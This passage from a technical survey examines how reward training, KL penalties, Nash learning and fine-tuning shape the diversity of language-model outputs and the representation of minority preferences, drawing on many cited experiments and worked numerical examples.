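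They then scored responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward fitted to the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time. One version of their method did so 32 percent of the time when it used the average reward, but 13 percent when it used the bottom percentile. Using a low percentile is useful for safety, but it could narrow outputs on matters of taste, because it penalizes responses that one group likes and another dislikes.

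Nash learning from human feedback is a form of the game-theoretic alignment described earlier. Munos and colleagues replace the scalar reward with a model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and then solve:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Nash learning can represent a cycle, and its solution may be a mixture of responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a mixture exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. In the 60–40 population, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning always gives A. A cycle alone doesn't guarantee a mixture, because if a fourth response beats all three in the cycle, the solution is that response alone.

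The mixture also doesn't match the population's first choices. In the cycle, C gets 60 percent although only 40 percent of judges rank it first, because the probabilities depend on the margins of the pairwise contests. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture is still less fragile than an optimized reward. In their nearly balanced cycle, a tiny change in the population switches which response has the highest reward, while the Nash probabilities barely move.

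A KL penalty makes the Nash solution less concentrated. For two responses with a 75–25 split and a neutral reference model, the penalized solution has odds of e^(0.25/β) to 1. At β = 0.1 this is about 12 to 1, compared with 59,049 to 1 for a Bradley–Terry reward. The difference comes from scale, since preference probabilities are bounded, like the rewards in IPO. In summarization tests, a large language model preferred the best Nash policy to an RLHF policy about 60 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that the Nash method is better, and it did not measure the variety of responses.

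*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* constructs a proportional policy from the same pairwise shares. For each response, it finds the worst result against any rival:

u(y) = minimum over y′ of P(y beats y′)

This share is an upper limit on the fraction of people who rank y first. In the 60–40 population, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, so each response gets at least 1/Σu times the fraction of people who rank it first, where Σu is the sum of the limits. In both examples the limits add up to 1, so the policy's probabilities match people's first choices exactly.

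That isn't always possible. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same happens in a population where half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Nobody in the first population ranks B first, and nobody in the second ranks A first, but a method that uses only pairwise shares can't tell the two populations apart. The proportional policy gives each response a probability of one third in both. In general, no method limited to pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of responses. M is enormous for free text, so a useful guarantee requires sorting responses into a few opinions or finding a favorable pattern in the comparisons.

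### Experiments with group sizes

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated two groups, one that preferred answers a schoolchild could understand and one that preferred answers only a specialist could follow. They varied the ratio between the groups, fitted one reward to the pooled comparisons, and tested it on each group.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
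| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had already happened when the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1. The same study also trained policies from Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three pairs of groups. With a single reward fitted at a ratio of 10 to 1, GPT-4, playing the minority, preferred the new policy to the original model in 45 to 46 percent of comparisons. With max-min training, the figure rose to 56 to 60 percent, and the majority's results were no worse. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the difference for any one pair is uncertain, but the minority did better with max-min training in all three. In one pair, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 preferred the max-min policy to the original model when playing either group, which suggests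 that part of the gain was general quality.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated judges preferred positive film reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews without regard to length, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This compromise served both groups without requiring a more varied policy.

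The proportional method works best where researchers can calculate the shares exactly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and every film got at least 49 percent of its proportional share, while RLHF and Nash learning gave at least one film nothing. However, the proportional method had a lower win rate against a uniformly random choice, 60 percent compared with about 77 percent. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions about favorite colors, the worst-served color got 9 percent of its share, compared with practically none under DPO. On ordinary instructions the advantage was smaller: 14 percent compared with DPO's 13 for groups that differed in expertise, and 50 compared with 38 for groups that differed in style. The paper attributes this to noise from the model that sorted the responses into groups.

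### Missing, outweighed or erased

A minority's view can be missing from the reward because the data contain too few of its comparisons or because a single score cannot represent them. Changing β can't recover the missing view. In the 60–40 example, the reward misses the majority's view in this way, and no positive β makes A more likely than B if the reference model is neutral.

A reward model can also capture a minority view accurately and still score it lower. If 26 percent of people prefer a response and the model predicts 26 percent, the prediction is correct, but the response still gets the lower reward. Changing that ranking requires a different rule for combining preferences, such as max-min, and a reason to favor that rule.

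Finally, a small β can erase a view that the reward represents accurately, as in the earlier 75–25 example, and a larger β can restore it.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a reward fails to capture the minority's view or captures it but ranks the majority's preference higher. A reward that correctly predicts a 74–26 split still picks the majority's response every time, so it scores badly on the minority's comparisons. The falling accuracy that Chakraborty and colleagues measured is consistent with either case. Comparing the predicted shares with the actual ones would distinguish the two, and sampling the policy at several values of β would show how much the penalty strength contributes to the loss of the minority's view.

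### Conditioning on the user

One objection is that none of this calls for a diverse policy. If the input identified each user's group, the model could give A to the 60 percent and B to the 40 percent, and everyone would get their first choice. On this view, the solution is to add that missing information.

The objection holds when the relevant facts are available, but often they are not. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that judges may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone recording it, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* makes the same point about group membership. The clustering method in *MaxMin-RLHF* can infer a judge's group, but it needs several comparisons from that person, and a new user has made none. People with the same recorded information may still disagree, so a reward fitted to each such group still pools their differing preferences.

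A model conditioned on the user still needs variety, because it must be able to give A to one user and B to another. Training on a pooled reward with a small β can make one of them too rare for later personalization to find by sampling.

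## Predictions about KL strength and direction that experiments contradict

Experiments have contradicted all of the following predictions, mostly without contradicting the mathematics. If a small β can erase a view that the reward represents accurately, a larger β should protect it, and a stronger penalty should generally keep a model's outputs more varied. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" suggest that supervised fine-tuning should preserve variety and that reward training should make a model forget more. If training merely sharpens the distribution, a higher sampling temperature should restore the lost variety.

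### A stronger penalty should preserve diversity

At the optimum, a stronger penalty does keep the policy closer to the reference model. With λ = 1/β, the tilted distribution's divergence from the reference model changes at the rate

d/dλ KL(G‖π_ref) = λ · Var(r)

This is never negative, so raising β never increases the divergence. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about training when there are several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, eventually settle on a single good answer. With a penalty, REINFORCE converges to a policy that keeps the good answers in their original proportions.

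The best-known test contradicts the prediction that a stronger KL penalty preserves diversity. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 or 1. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. Higher penalties gave less varied summaries, and generally worse ones. The reference model was the supervised model, whose summaries varied far more than those of the RLHF model trained at β = 0.05, so a lack of variety in the reference does not explain the result.

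The theorem allows this because it concerns distance from the reference model, not variety. Suppose a reference model can give 50 poor responses (reward 0), one decent response (reward 0.8), and ten excellent but very rare responses (reward 1).

| | Poor responses | Decent response | Excellent responses | Effective number of responses | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 14.3 | 0 |
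| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 10.6 | 6.66 |

The stronger penalty keeps the policy much closer to the reference model but leaves it almost no variety. Nobody knows whether the summarization rewards had this shape. Training may also have stopped short of the optimum. Kirk and colleagues rescaled the advantages to a standard size, so noise in a large penalty could have driven full-sized updates even when the reward hardly mattered. They don't report the KL divergence each run reached. If it fell as β rose, the runs at least moved in the direction the theorem predicts, but if it didn't, training failed to follow the optimum.

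*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also argues that a policy can stay close to the reference model in KL and still concentrate on a few high-reward responses. A larger divergence allows more concentration. With a limit of 10 nats, all of a policy's probability can fall in a region that holds one part in 22,000 of the reference model's probability. But policies within the limit don't all score equally under the penalized objective, because its only optimum is the tilted distribution.

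Newer tests with answer checkers fit the theory better. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model with six KL penalty strengths (β) from 0.001 to 0.3. In a domain called PantryPlan, the model's conditional-diversity score went from 0.91 to 0.93 at β = 0.3, and its final pass@8 was 82.5 percent. An alternative method, rehearsing correct solutions found during training, scored 0.56 and 79.7 percent. In another domain, MathIR, the same penalty again gave more diversity than rehearsal (0.10 against 0.04), but a much lower pass@8 (20.7 percent against 81.6 percent).

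The formula for the target's success rate suggests why. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. If the starting model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the optimum's pass@8 on it is 86 percent, but if the starting model solves it only 0.1 percent of the time, pass@8 is 20 percent. A strong penalty therefore does little harm when the starting model is already capable and varied. Chen, Zheng and colleagues set β to zero in their study of overtraining because earlier work had found the penalty harmful when the reward is exact.

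The penalty also preserves unwanted outputs. Li, Pandey and Chen raised β to 0.3 in the multiplication network whose checker accepted one wrong answer per problem. The wrong answers' share of the probability on accepted answers returned to its original 12.8 percent, as the theorem requires, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. With that share, the network would have been right at most 87 percent of the time even if it had given only accepted answers.

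These results are all consistent with the theorem about the optimum, but the summarization sweep refutes either the informal idea that staying close to a varied model guarantees variety or the assumption that training reaches the optimum.

### Supervised fine-tuning should keep variety

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the distribution p that produced its data, because its loss for a prompt is

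−Σ p(y) ln π(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

If forward KL is mass-covering, fine-tuned models should stay varied, but in comparisons with the base model, such as the Olmo 3 measurements, fine-tuning removed much of the variety. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments with OPT models, the largest fine-tuned model scored 0.45 for semantic diversity, and the RLHF model trained from it scored 0.06. This gives the prediction some support, but the experiments didn't compare fine-tuned models with the base model.

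Dang and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity while fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for ten epochs. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The model gave fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic operations, and its solutions became more alike in meaning. By the end, it put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

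Forward KL makes a policy cover its target, but the target is the training data. Suppose people would answer the prime-number prompt with 23 and 29 equally often, but the dataset happens to contain only one answer, 23. The table compares two policies.

| | Loss on the dataset | Forward KL to people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 29 with probability 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0 |
| 23 with probability 0.99, 29 with 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

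Training favors the second policy because it covers everything in the dataset. More answers per prompt would reduce the problem, but many datasets have only one. A dataset can also be narrow because a single teacher model wrote it, and then even unlimited data from that teacher would produce a narrow student.

Overfitting explains how this can hurt performance on new problems. Dang and colleagues reproduced the pattern using a linear classifier with two possible answers. After the classifier had separated its training examples, its weights kept growing, which made it more confident about every test example, whether its answer was right or wrong.

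Suppose such a classifier favors the right answer on 80 percent of test examples and the wrong one on the rest, always with 62 percent confidence. Sampling its answers gives a pass@1 of 57 percent and a pass@8 of 99.5 percent. If its weights grow tenfold, it still favors the same answer on every example, but its confidence rises to 99.3 percent. Pass@1 then rises to 80 percent, and pass@8 falls to 81 percent.

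Dang and colleagues saw the same split in the language model, whose success rates moved toward 0 and 1. They connect this to pass@k with an inequality, in which ρ is a problem's success rate and both the mean and the variance are over problems:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ( (1 − mean ρ)² + Var(ρ) )^(k/2)

Higher variance lowers the bound, but the bound can be loose when k is above 2. In the two-problem benchmark from the start, training raises the bound on pass@4 from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the actual pass@4 falls. The inequality therefore doesn't prove that variance caused the drop, but the measured success rates make that likely.

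Two further results suggest that pass@k falls because of the data and the length of training. Averaging the weights of the first-epoch checkpoint and the final one almost completely restored pass@k and also improved pass@1. Both checkpoints were trained with the same forward-KL loss, so the direction of KL cannot explain why the earlier one was more varied. When Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 114,000 varied problems in mathematics, science and coding, pass@k on competition problems rose more slowly but never fell. That experiment changed the model and the test as well as the data, so it is weak evidence on its own.

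*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured token-level and output-level variety after each stage of a controlled pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected them differently. A high-entropy next-token distribution therefore doesn't guarantee varied responses.

The identity between the fine-tuning loss and forward KL still holds despite these results. The mistake is to assume that the training data are as varied as the base model's outputs, or as the answers people would give.

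### Mode-seeking training should forget more

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reward training causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, where forgetting means losing accuracy on tasks that the new training does not cover. If reward training fits some regions of a target and abandons others, it should cause more forgetting.

Each model was trained on one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). It was then tested on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The supervised runs used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

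| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
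| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen, Razin and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which the target has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy is a single bell curve that starts on the old peak, forward KL causes less forgetting than reverse KL, as the usual intuition predicts. By the time the policy has gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

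Because a language model can do many things at once, another experiment used a policy with two bell curves, one already on the old peak and a spare one near the new task. Forward KL stretched the spare curve and moved probability from the old curve to cover the new peak, which reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the spare curve onto the new peak and left the old one almost unchanged.

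The forward-KL runs drew their data only from the new peak. Mass-covering does not protect regions missing from the data, so expecting it to do so here is the same mistake as expecting a narrow dataset to preserve variety. The simulation compares the training methods as people use them, rather than the two directions of KL with equal access to the same target.

The simulation also cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen, Razin and colleagues got nearly the same results with β = 0 as with β = 0.05, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Without a KL penalty, the RL objective no longer equals a reverse KL to any tilted distribution. Lambert similarly warns in his lecture that the penalty on the reward and the shape of the optimization are different things.

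Forgetting depended instead on whether the model learned from its own recent outputs. Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new responses at the start of each pass and trained only on the correct ones. Its accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion without using a KL penalty. They trained dozens of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and compared forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. GRPO left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. On the chemistry questions, a version of REINFORCE that ignored wrong answers forgot as little as GRPO. An offline method that learned from wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so penalties for mistakes do not explain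 the difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves on the new task, measured by KL(π_ref‖π). They tested this with a small network that is shown an image of a digit and must name any digit of the same parity. A quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about images of clothing. For the language models, a quadratic curve accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

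They then used supervised learning to train the small network on the fully correct labels closest in KL to its original predictions. These labels are the filtered model, and the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. A forward-KL fit to a good target thus caused less forgetting than the supposedly protective mode-seeking method, which is hard to explain if the direction of KL determines how much a network forgets.

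The language-model results from Chen, Razin and colleagues seem to conflict with this. One of their supervised methods trained on the starting model's own correct responses, which are samples from the filtered model, and caused far more forgetting than GRPO. They also report that the link between KL and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. A likely reason is that the small network learned from exact target probabilities, whereas the language models learned from a finite sample at a high learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then never reached the same accuracy on the task.

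Shenfeld and colleagues also state a theorem that policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. That policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so the theorem appears to contradict Dang and colleagues' proof that unpenalized training ends with one answer. But the theorem describes training as repeatedly filtering the policy's outputs and fitting the policy to what remains, while the proof follows individual gradient steps.

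The difference may be small for forgetting. In the earlier example with two correct answers at 0.3 and 0.1, the closest policy that is 99 percent correct has a forward KL of 2.09 from the starting model. Gradient ascent reaches the same accuracy with a forward KL of 2.20, even though it widens the ratio between the correct answers from 3:1 to 24:1. Supervised training that favored the rarer answer by 24:1 would have a forward KL of 2.84. A policy can therefore lose most of a minority answer's probability while moving only slightly farther than necessary, so reward training could narrow a model without causing much forgetting.

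Single-attempt accuracy can also hide losses on other tasks. After Li and colleagues trained a model on database queries with GRPO, it solved fewer mathematics problems when given many attempts at each.

These experiments contradict only the informal label, because the theorems about KL direction describe how a policy fits a target for a given prompt. Forgetting happens on prompts that neither method trains on, and it depends on how changes to shared parameters affect the policy's outputs on those prompts.

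### A higher temperature should undo the collapse

If training had merely sharpened the reference model, the policy would be proportional to π_ref(y)^s for some s above 1. Sampling whole responses at temperature T means drawing them in proportion to π(y)^(1/T), so setting T = s would restore the reference model exactly. The tilted distribution behaves differently:

G(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp( r(y)/(βT) )

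Raising the temperature weakens the reward, as a larger β would, but it also flattens the reference model. The result equals π_ref only if

r(y) = β(T − 1) · ln π_ref(y) + constant

that is, only if the reward was nothing more than a measure of how likely the reference model already found each response. At very high temperatures, the policy approaches an even spread over all strings, including meaningless ones.

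In the four-response example with β = 0.1, a temperature of about 3.6 restores the reference model's entropy of 1.14 but not its probabilities.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| The same optimum at temperature 3.6 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

C is still the most common response, at nearly three times its original probability. Matching entropies, as Yue and colleagues did, therefore does not necessarily recover the base model's pass@k.

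Real software applies temperature to each token in turn, which is yet another operation. Suppose a model starts half its responses with a word that has one possible continuation, and the other half with a word that has 100 equally likely continuations. At a temperature of 2, flattening the distribution over whole responses would raise the second word's share to 91 percent, but flattening token by token leaves it at 50 percent because the software renormalizes the probabilities at every step.

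Mistakes also accumulate over a long response. If a higher temperature raises the per-token chance of a ruinous mistake from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of avoiding such a mistake for 500 tokens falls from 61 percent to less than 1 percent.

Dang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Gemma model at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Higher temperatures improved pass@k, but the score never reached that of the final weight-averaged model at any point in training. At a temperature of 1.5, success rates were less polarized, but average accuracy fell. Min-p sampling did not remove this trade-off.

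Even pure sharpening would leave a trade-off between pass@1 and pass@8. In the two-answer classifier, a temperature of 10 exactly reverses the tenfold growth in the weights, so pass@8 returns to 99.5 percent but pass@1 returns to 57 percent.

The model still contains some of the variety that ordinary sampling misses. Across the Gemma checkpoints, the best pass@2 with standard sampling methods was 57 percent, while choosing each problem's two most probable final answers would have given 76 percent. For four attempts, the figures were 67 and 83 percent. Part of this gap arises because independent draws often repeat an answer, so a method that avoids repetition can help where a higher temperature cannot.

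*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that there is anything to recover. It compared several RL-trained models with their starting models at 1, 5 and 10 attempts and found that pass@k generally rose along with pass@1, with no consistent collapse. It concludes that standard decoding seems enough to capture the full range of valid reasoning. Ten attempts are too few to support that broad a claim, because the losses in RLVR often appear only at much larger k, such as the 256 attempts Chen, Zheng and colleagues used. The result does show that someone who draws only a few samples may never notice a loss.

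A change in temperature does not account for the difference between the trained model and the reference model, so training does more than sharpen the reference model. The formula for the tilted distribution is consistent with this result, and predicts it whenever the reward depends on more than the reference model's own probabilities.

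## Variety of wording and variety of content

The theories of collapse assign probabilities to strings, so two love stories that differ by a comma are different responses in these theories. Users care more about kinds of answers. Someone who asks for ten stories would rather get a mix of love stories and ghost stories than ten love stories worded differently. A policy incurs a large KL penalty for repeating one string, but a small one for writing only one kind of story.

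### The cost of dropping a kind of answer

Let A be any set of responses, such as all love stories, and let m be its total probability under the reference model. Conditioning the reference model on A divides the probability of each response in A by m, so π_ref(y) = m · π_ref(y|A). For a policy q that gives only responses in A, substituting this into the KL divergence yields

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π_ref(·|A)) + ln(1/m)

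The first term is zero when q is the conditioned reference model, so −ln m is the lowest possible KL divergence from the reference model for a model that gives only responses in A. Dymetman proves this for the set of correct responses, but the proof works for any set.

A story of a few hundred words might have a probability of e^−100 under the reference model. A policy that always wrote that story would have a KL of 100 nats, a penalty of 10 at β = 0.1. If 20 percent of the reference model's stories are love stories, restricting the model to love stories gives a KL of only −ln 0.2 = 1.6 nats, a penalty of 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.0016 at β = 0.001. Excluding only love stories gives a KL of 0.22 nats, a penalty of 0.022 at β = 0.1.

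The most common of K kinds has a probability of at least 1/K under the reference policy, so a policy can produce only that kind while its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln K nats. Even with a thousand kinds, this limit is 6.9 nats.

### High entropy with few kinds of answers

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, a paper on agents whose text a program converts into actions, splits the divergence between these two levels. If z is the kind of response that y belongs to, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives

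KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π(z)‖π_ref(z)) + E_{z∼π}[ KL(π(y|z)‖π_ref(y|z)) ]

The first term measures how far the mix of kinds has moved, and the second measures how far the wording has moved within each kind. If the reward depends only on the kind, the optimal policy leaves the distribution of wordings within each kind unchanged, just as it leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged under a 0-or-1 checker. The problem then reduces to choosing the mix of kinds, and β stays the same.

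Entropy splits the same way, into the entropy of the kinds plus the average entropy of the wording within each kind. Suppose a reference model writes five kinds of story equally often, with 100 nats of wording entropy in each. Suppose also that one kind earns 0.2 more reward than the others.

| β | Share of the favored kind | Effective number of kinds | Entropy of whole stories |
|---|---|---|---|
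| Reference model | 20% | 5.0 | 101.6 |
| 1 | 23% | 5.0 | 101.6 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3.1 | 101.1 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 1.4 | 100.3 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.0 | 100.0 |

Four of the five kinds nearly disappear, but entropy falls by less than 2 percent. If the favored kind had 110 nats of wording entropy, total entropy would instead rise from 103.6 to 110 nats as the other kinds vanished.

High entropy may not reflect any content. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training with a strong entropy bonus that left nearly every token with high entropy and the text largely meaningless.

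Token entropy still carries some information about variety of content. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports a regression in which higher entropy per token was associated with greater semantic diversity among sampled responses. The slope was nearly three times as steep for fine-tuned models as for base models, so the same entropy can accompany different amounts of semantic diversity before and after fine-tuning.

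### The open-ended chat experiment

To measure both levels, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then drew ten responses to each prompt in NoveltyBench, a test of whether models can give distinct but valid answers.

The table reports three measures of variety. The n-gram score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for the number expected by chance. The embedding score converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between vectors. The last measure estimates how many distinct answers the ten responses contain. The table also gives the average score from a second reward model that was not used in training.

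| | Test reward | n-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

(RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt.)

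GRPO made the wording more varied and reduced embedding diversity by 12 percent, but the number of distinct answers barely changed. The responses may have adopted a common tone or format, which would bring their embeddings closer together without removing any answers.

MARA, which rewards good responses more when the reference model assigns them low probability, raised n-gram diversity further. Its forward-KL version also gave the most distinct answers and the highest test reward, but neither version restored the base model's embedding diversity. The gain of 0.66 distinct answers over GRPO is less than two standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so it is at most weak evidence of a real difference.

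MARA's target gives every good string the same probability, so each kind of answer gets a share proportional to the number of good strings it contains. This may help explain the mixed result. If one kind of story had e^110 good versions and another had e^100, the first would be about 22,000 times as likely under the target. Training probably stopped far from that optimum, but the target still encourages varied wording much more directly than varied content.

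### When the two levels move in opposite directions

The Olmo 3 measurements show a larger gap between wording and content. On WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of dissimilar stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Part of the rise in n-gram diversity may come from less repetition, because base models often repeat phrases at low temperatures. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model.

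Reward training was not the source of this pattern, since the RL stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks.

Content can also vary at several levels. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of responses contradicted each other. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning model lost 78 percent of its embedding diversity, but contradictions still outweighed agreement. The researchers could not tell whether these contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence. In the direct-answer model, contradictions no longer outweighed agreement.

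*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which compares studies of diversity after post-training, lists similar results from Guo and colleagues. Across five text-generation tasks, instruction tuning tended to make vocabulary more varied but syntax and meaning less varied. In another study in the comparison, alignment made separate responses more alike but put more perspectives into each one. A person who reads one such response may see more views than before, though a second response would add little.

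Embedding similarity can also fall because of superficial changes rather than new content. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), prompting GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash for varied teaching material reduced overlap in wording by 33.6 percent and embedding similarity by 28.0 percent, partly because the mathematics problems used more varied numbers. The mix of problem types and feedback types barely changed.

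### Counting only valid answers

Programs allow a stricter test, because running two programs shows whether they do the same thing. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming prompts that described the input but not what the program should do with it. They sampled 32 programs per prompt and called a program valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. They counted two valid programs as the same if their outputs were identical.

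Reinforcement learning made the programs less varied in wording and syntax than supervised fine-tuning did, but increased their "effective semantic diversity", which takes validity into account. This was because many more of the preference-tuned models' programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, these models produced more duplicates than supervised ones did.

In an invented example, one model writes 4 valid programs out of 32, all different, while another writes 26 valid programs that do 13 different things. The second model repeats itself more but produces over three times as many distinct valid programs. Reward training can therefore narrow the distribution among correct answers and still increase the number of distinct correct answers in a small sample, because the model is correct more often.

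However, the pairwise score, as printed, counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program half the time and failed otherwise would score about 0.5, so some of the reported gain could come from validity alone.

For stories, Shypula and colleagues used a language model to judge both quality and similarity. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning increased variety in wording but reduced the judged variety of ideas. When they weighted the scores by quality, reinforcement learning again did better than supervised fine-tuning. A model's apparent variety therefore depends on whether the measure counts poor stories.

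### Would a divergence over meanings help?

Applying the KL penalty to changes in the mix of kinds, instead of changes in the probabilities of strings, would help little if β stayed the same. If the reward depends only on the kind, both penalties lead to the same mix, and keeping only a kind with reference probability m still gives a KL divergence of −ln m.

A better approach would give the two terms of the chain rule separate weights:

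maximize over π:  E[r] − β_c · KL(π(z)‖π_ref(z)) − β_w · E_{z∼π}[ KL(π(y|z)‖π_ref(y|z)) ]

In the five-story example, setting β_c to 1 would limit the favored kind to 23 percent, while a small β_w would let training improve the writing within each kind. An ordinary KL penalty cannot do both, because a β large enough to preserve the mix of kinds also keeps the wording close to the reference model's. The weight β_w should not be zero, because the optimum would then use only the highest-scoring strings of each kind.

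Switching to forward KL would help less than the term "mass-covering" implies. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits forward KL in the same way for two groups, correct and incorrect responses, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If the five-story policy wrote one kind of story 99 percent of the time and split the rest evenly among the other four, forward KL between the mixes would be 3.2 nats, compared with 1.5 for reverse KL, but at β = 0.001 either penalty would be negligible.

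Another option is to measure how far apart the meanings are. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* that f-divergences don't account for similarity in meaning. If the reference model describes a picture as "cat", the Jensen–Shannon divergence is no smaller for a policy that says "kitten" than for one that says "table". The Wasserstein distance is the shortest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, with similar words placed closer together.

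Applied to whole stories, this penalty would have a sharp threshold. Each story's reference probability would move to the story with the highest reward minus β times the distance. If the five kinds were one unit apart and stories of the same kind were at zero distance, every kind would keep its 20 percent at any β above 0.2. Below that, the favored kind would take all the probability. Na and colleagues apply a smoothed version to the next token, so it does not directly protect kinds of responses. In dialogue tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it had higher win rates against KL than other f-divergences did, but win rates don't measure variety.

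### Groups and their reference probabilities

Penalizing kinds of responses requires a way to sort responses into groups. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether two responses mean the same thing, then estimates each group's probability from its share of the samples. Its reward trains the model to produce correct responses that form one tight group, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness. Grouping by meaning can therefore be used to reduce variety of content as well as to preserve it.

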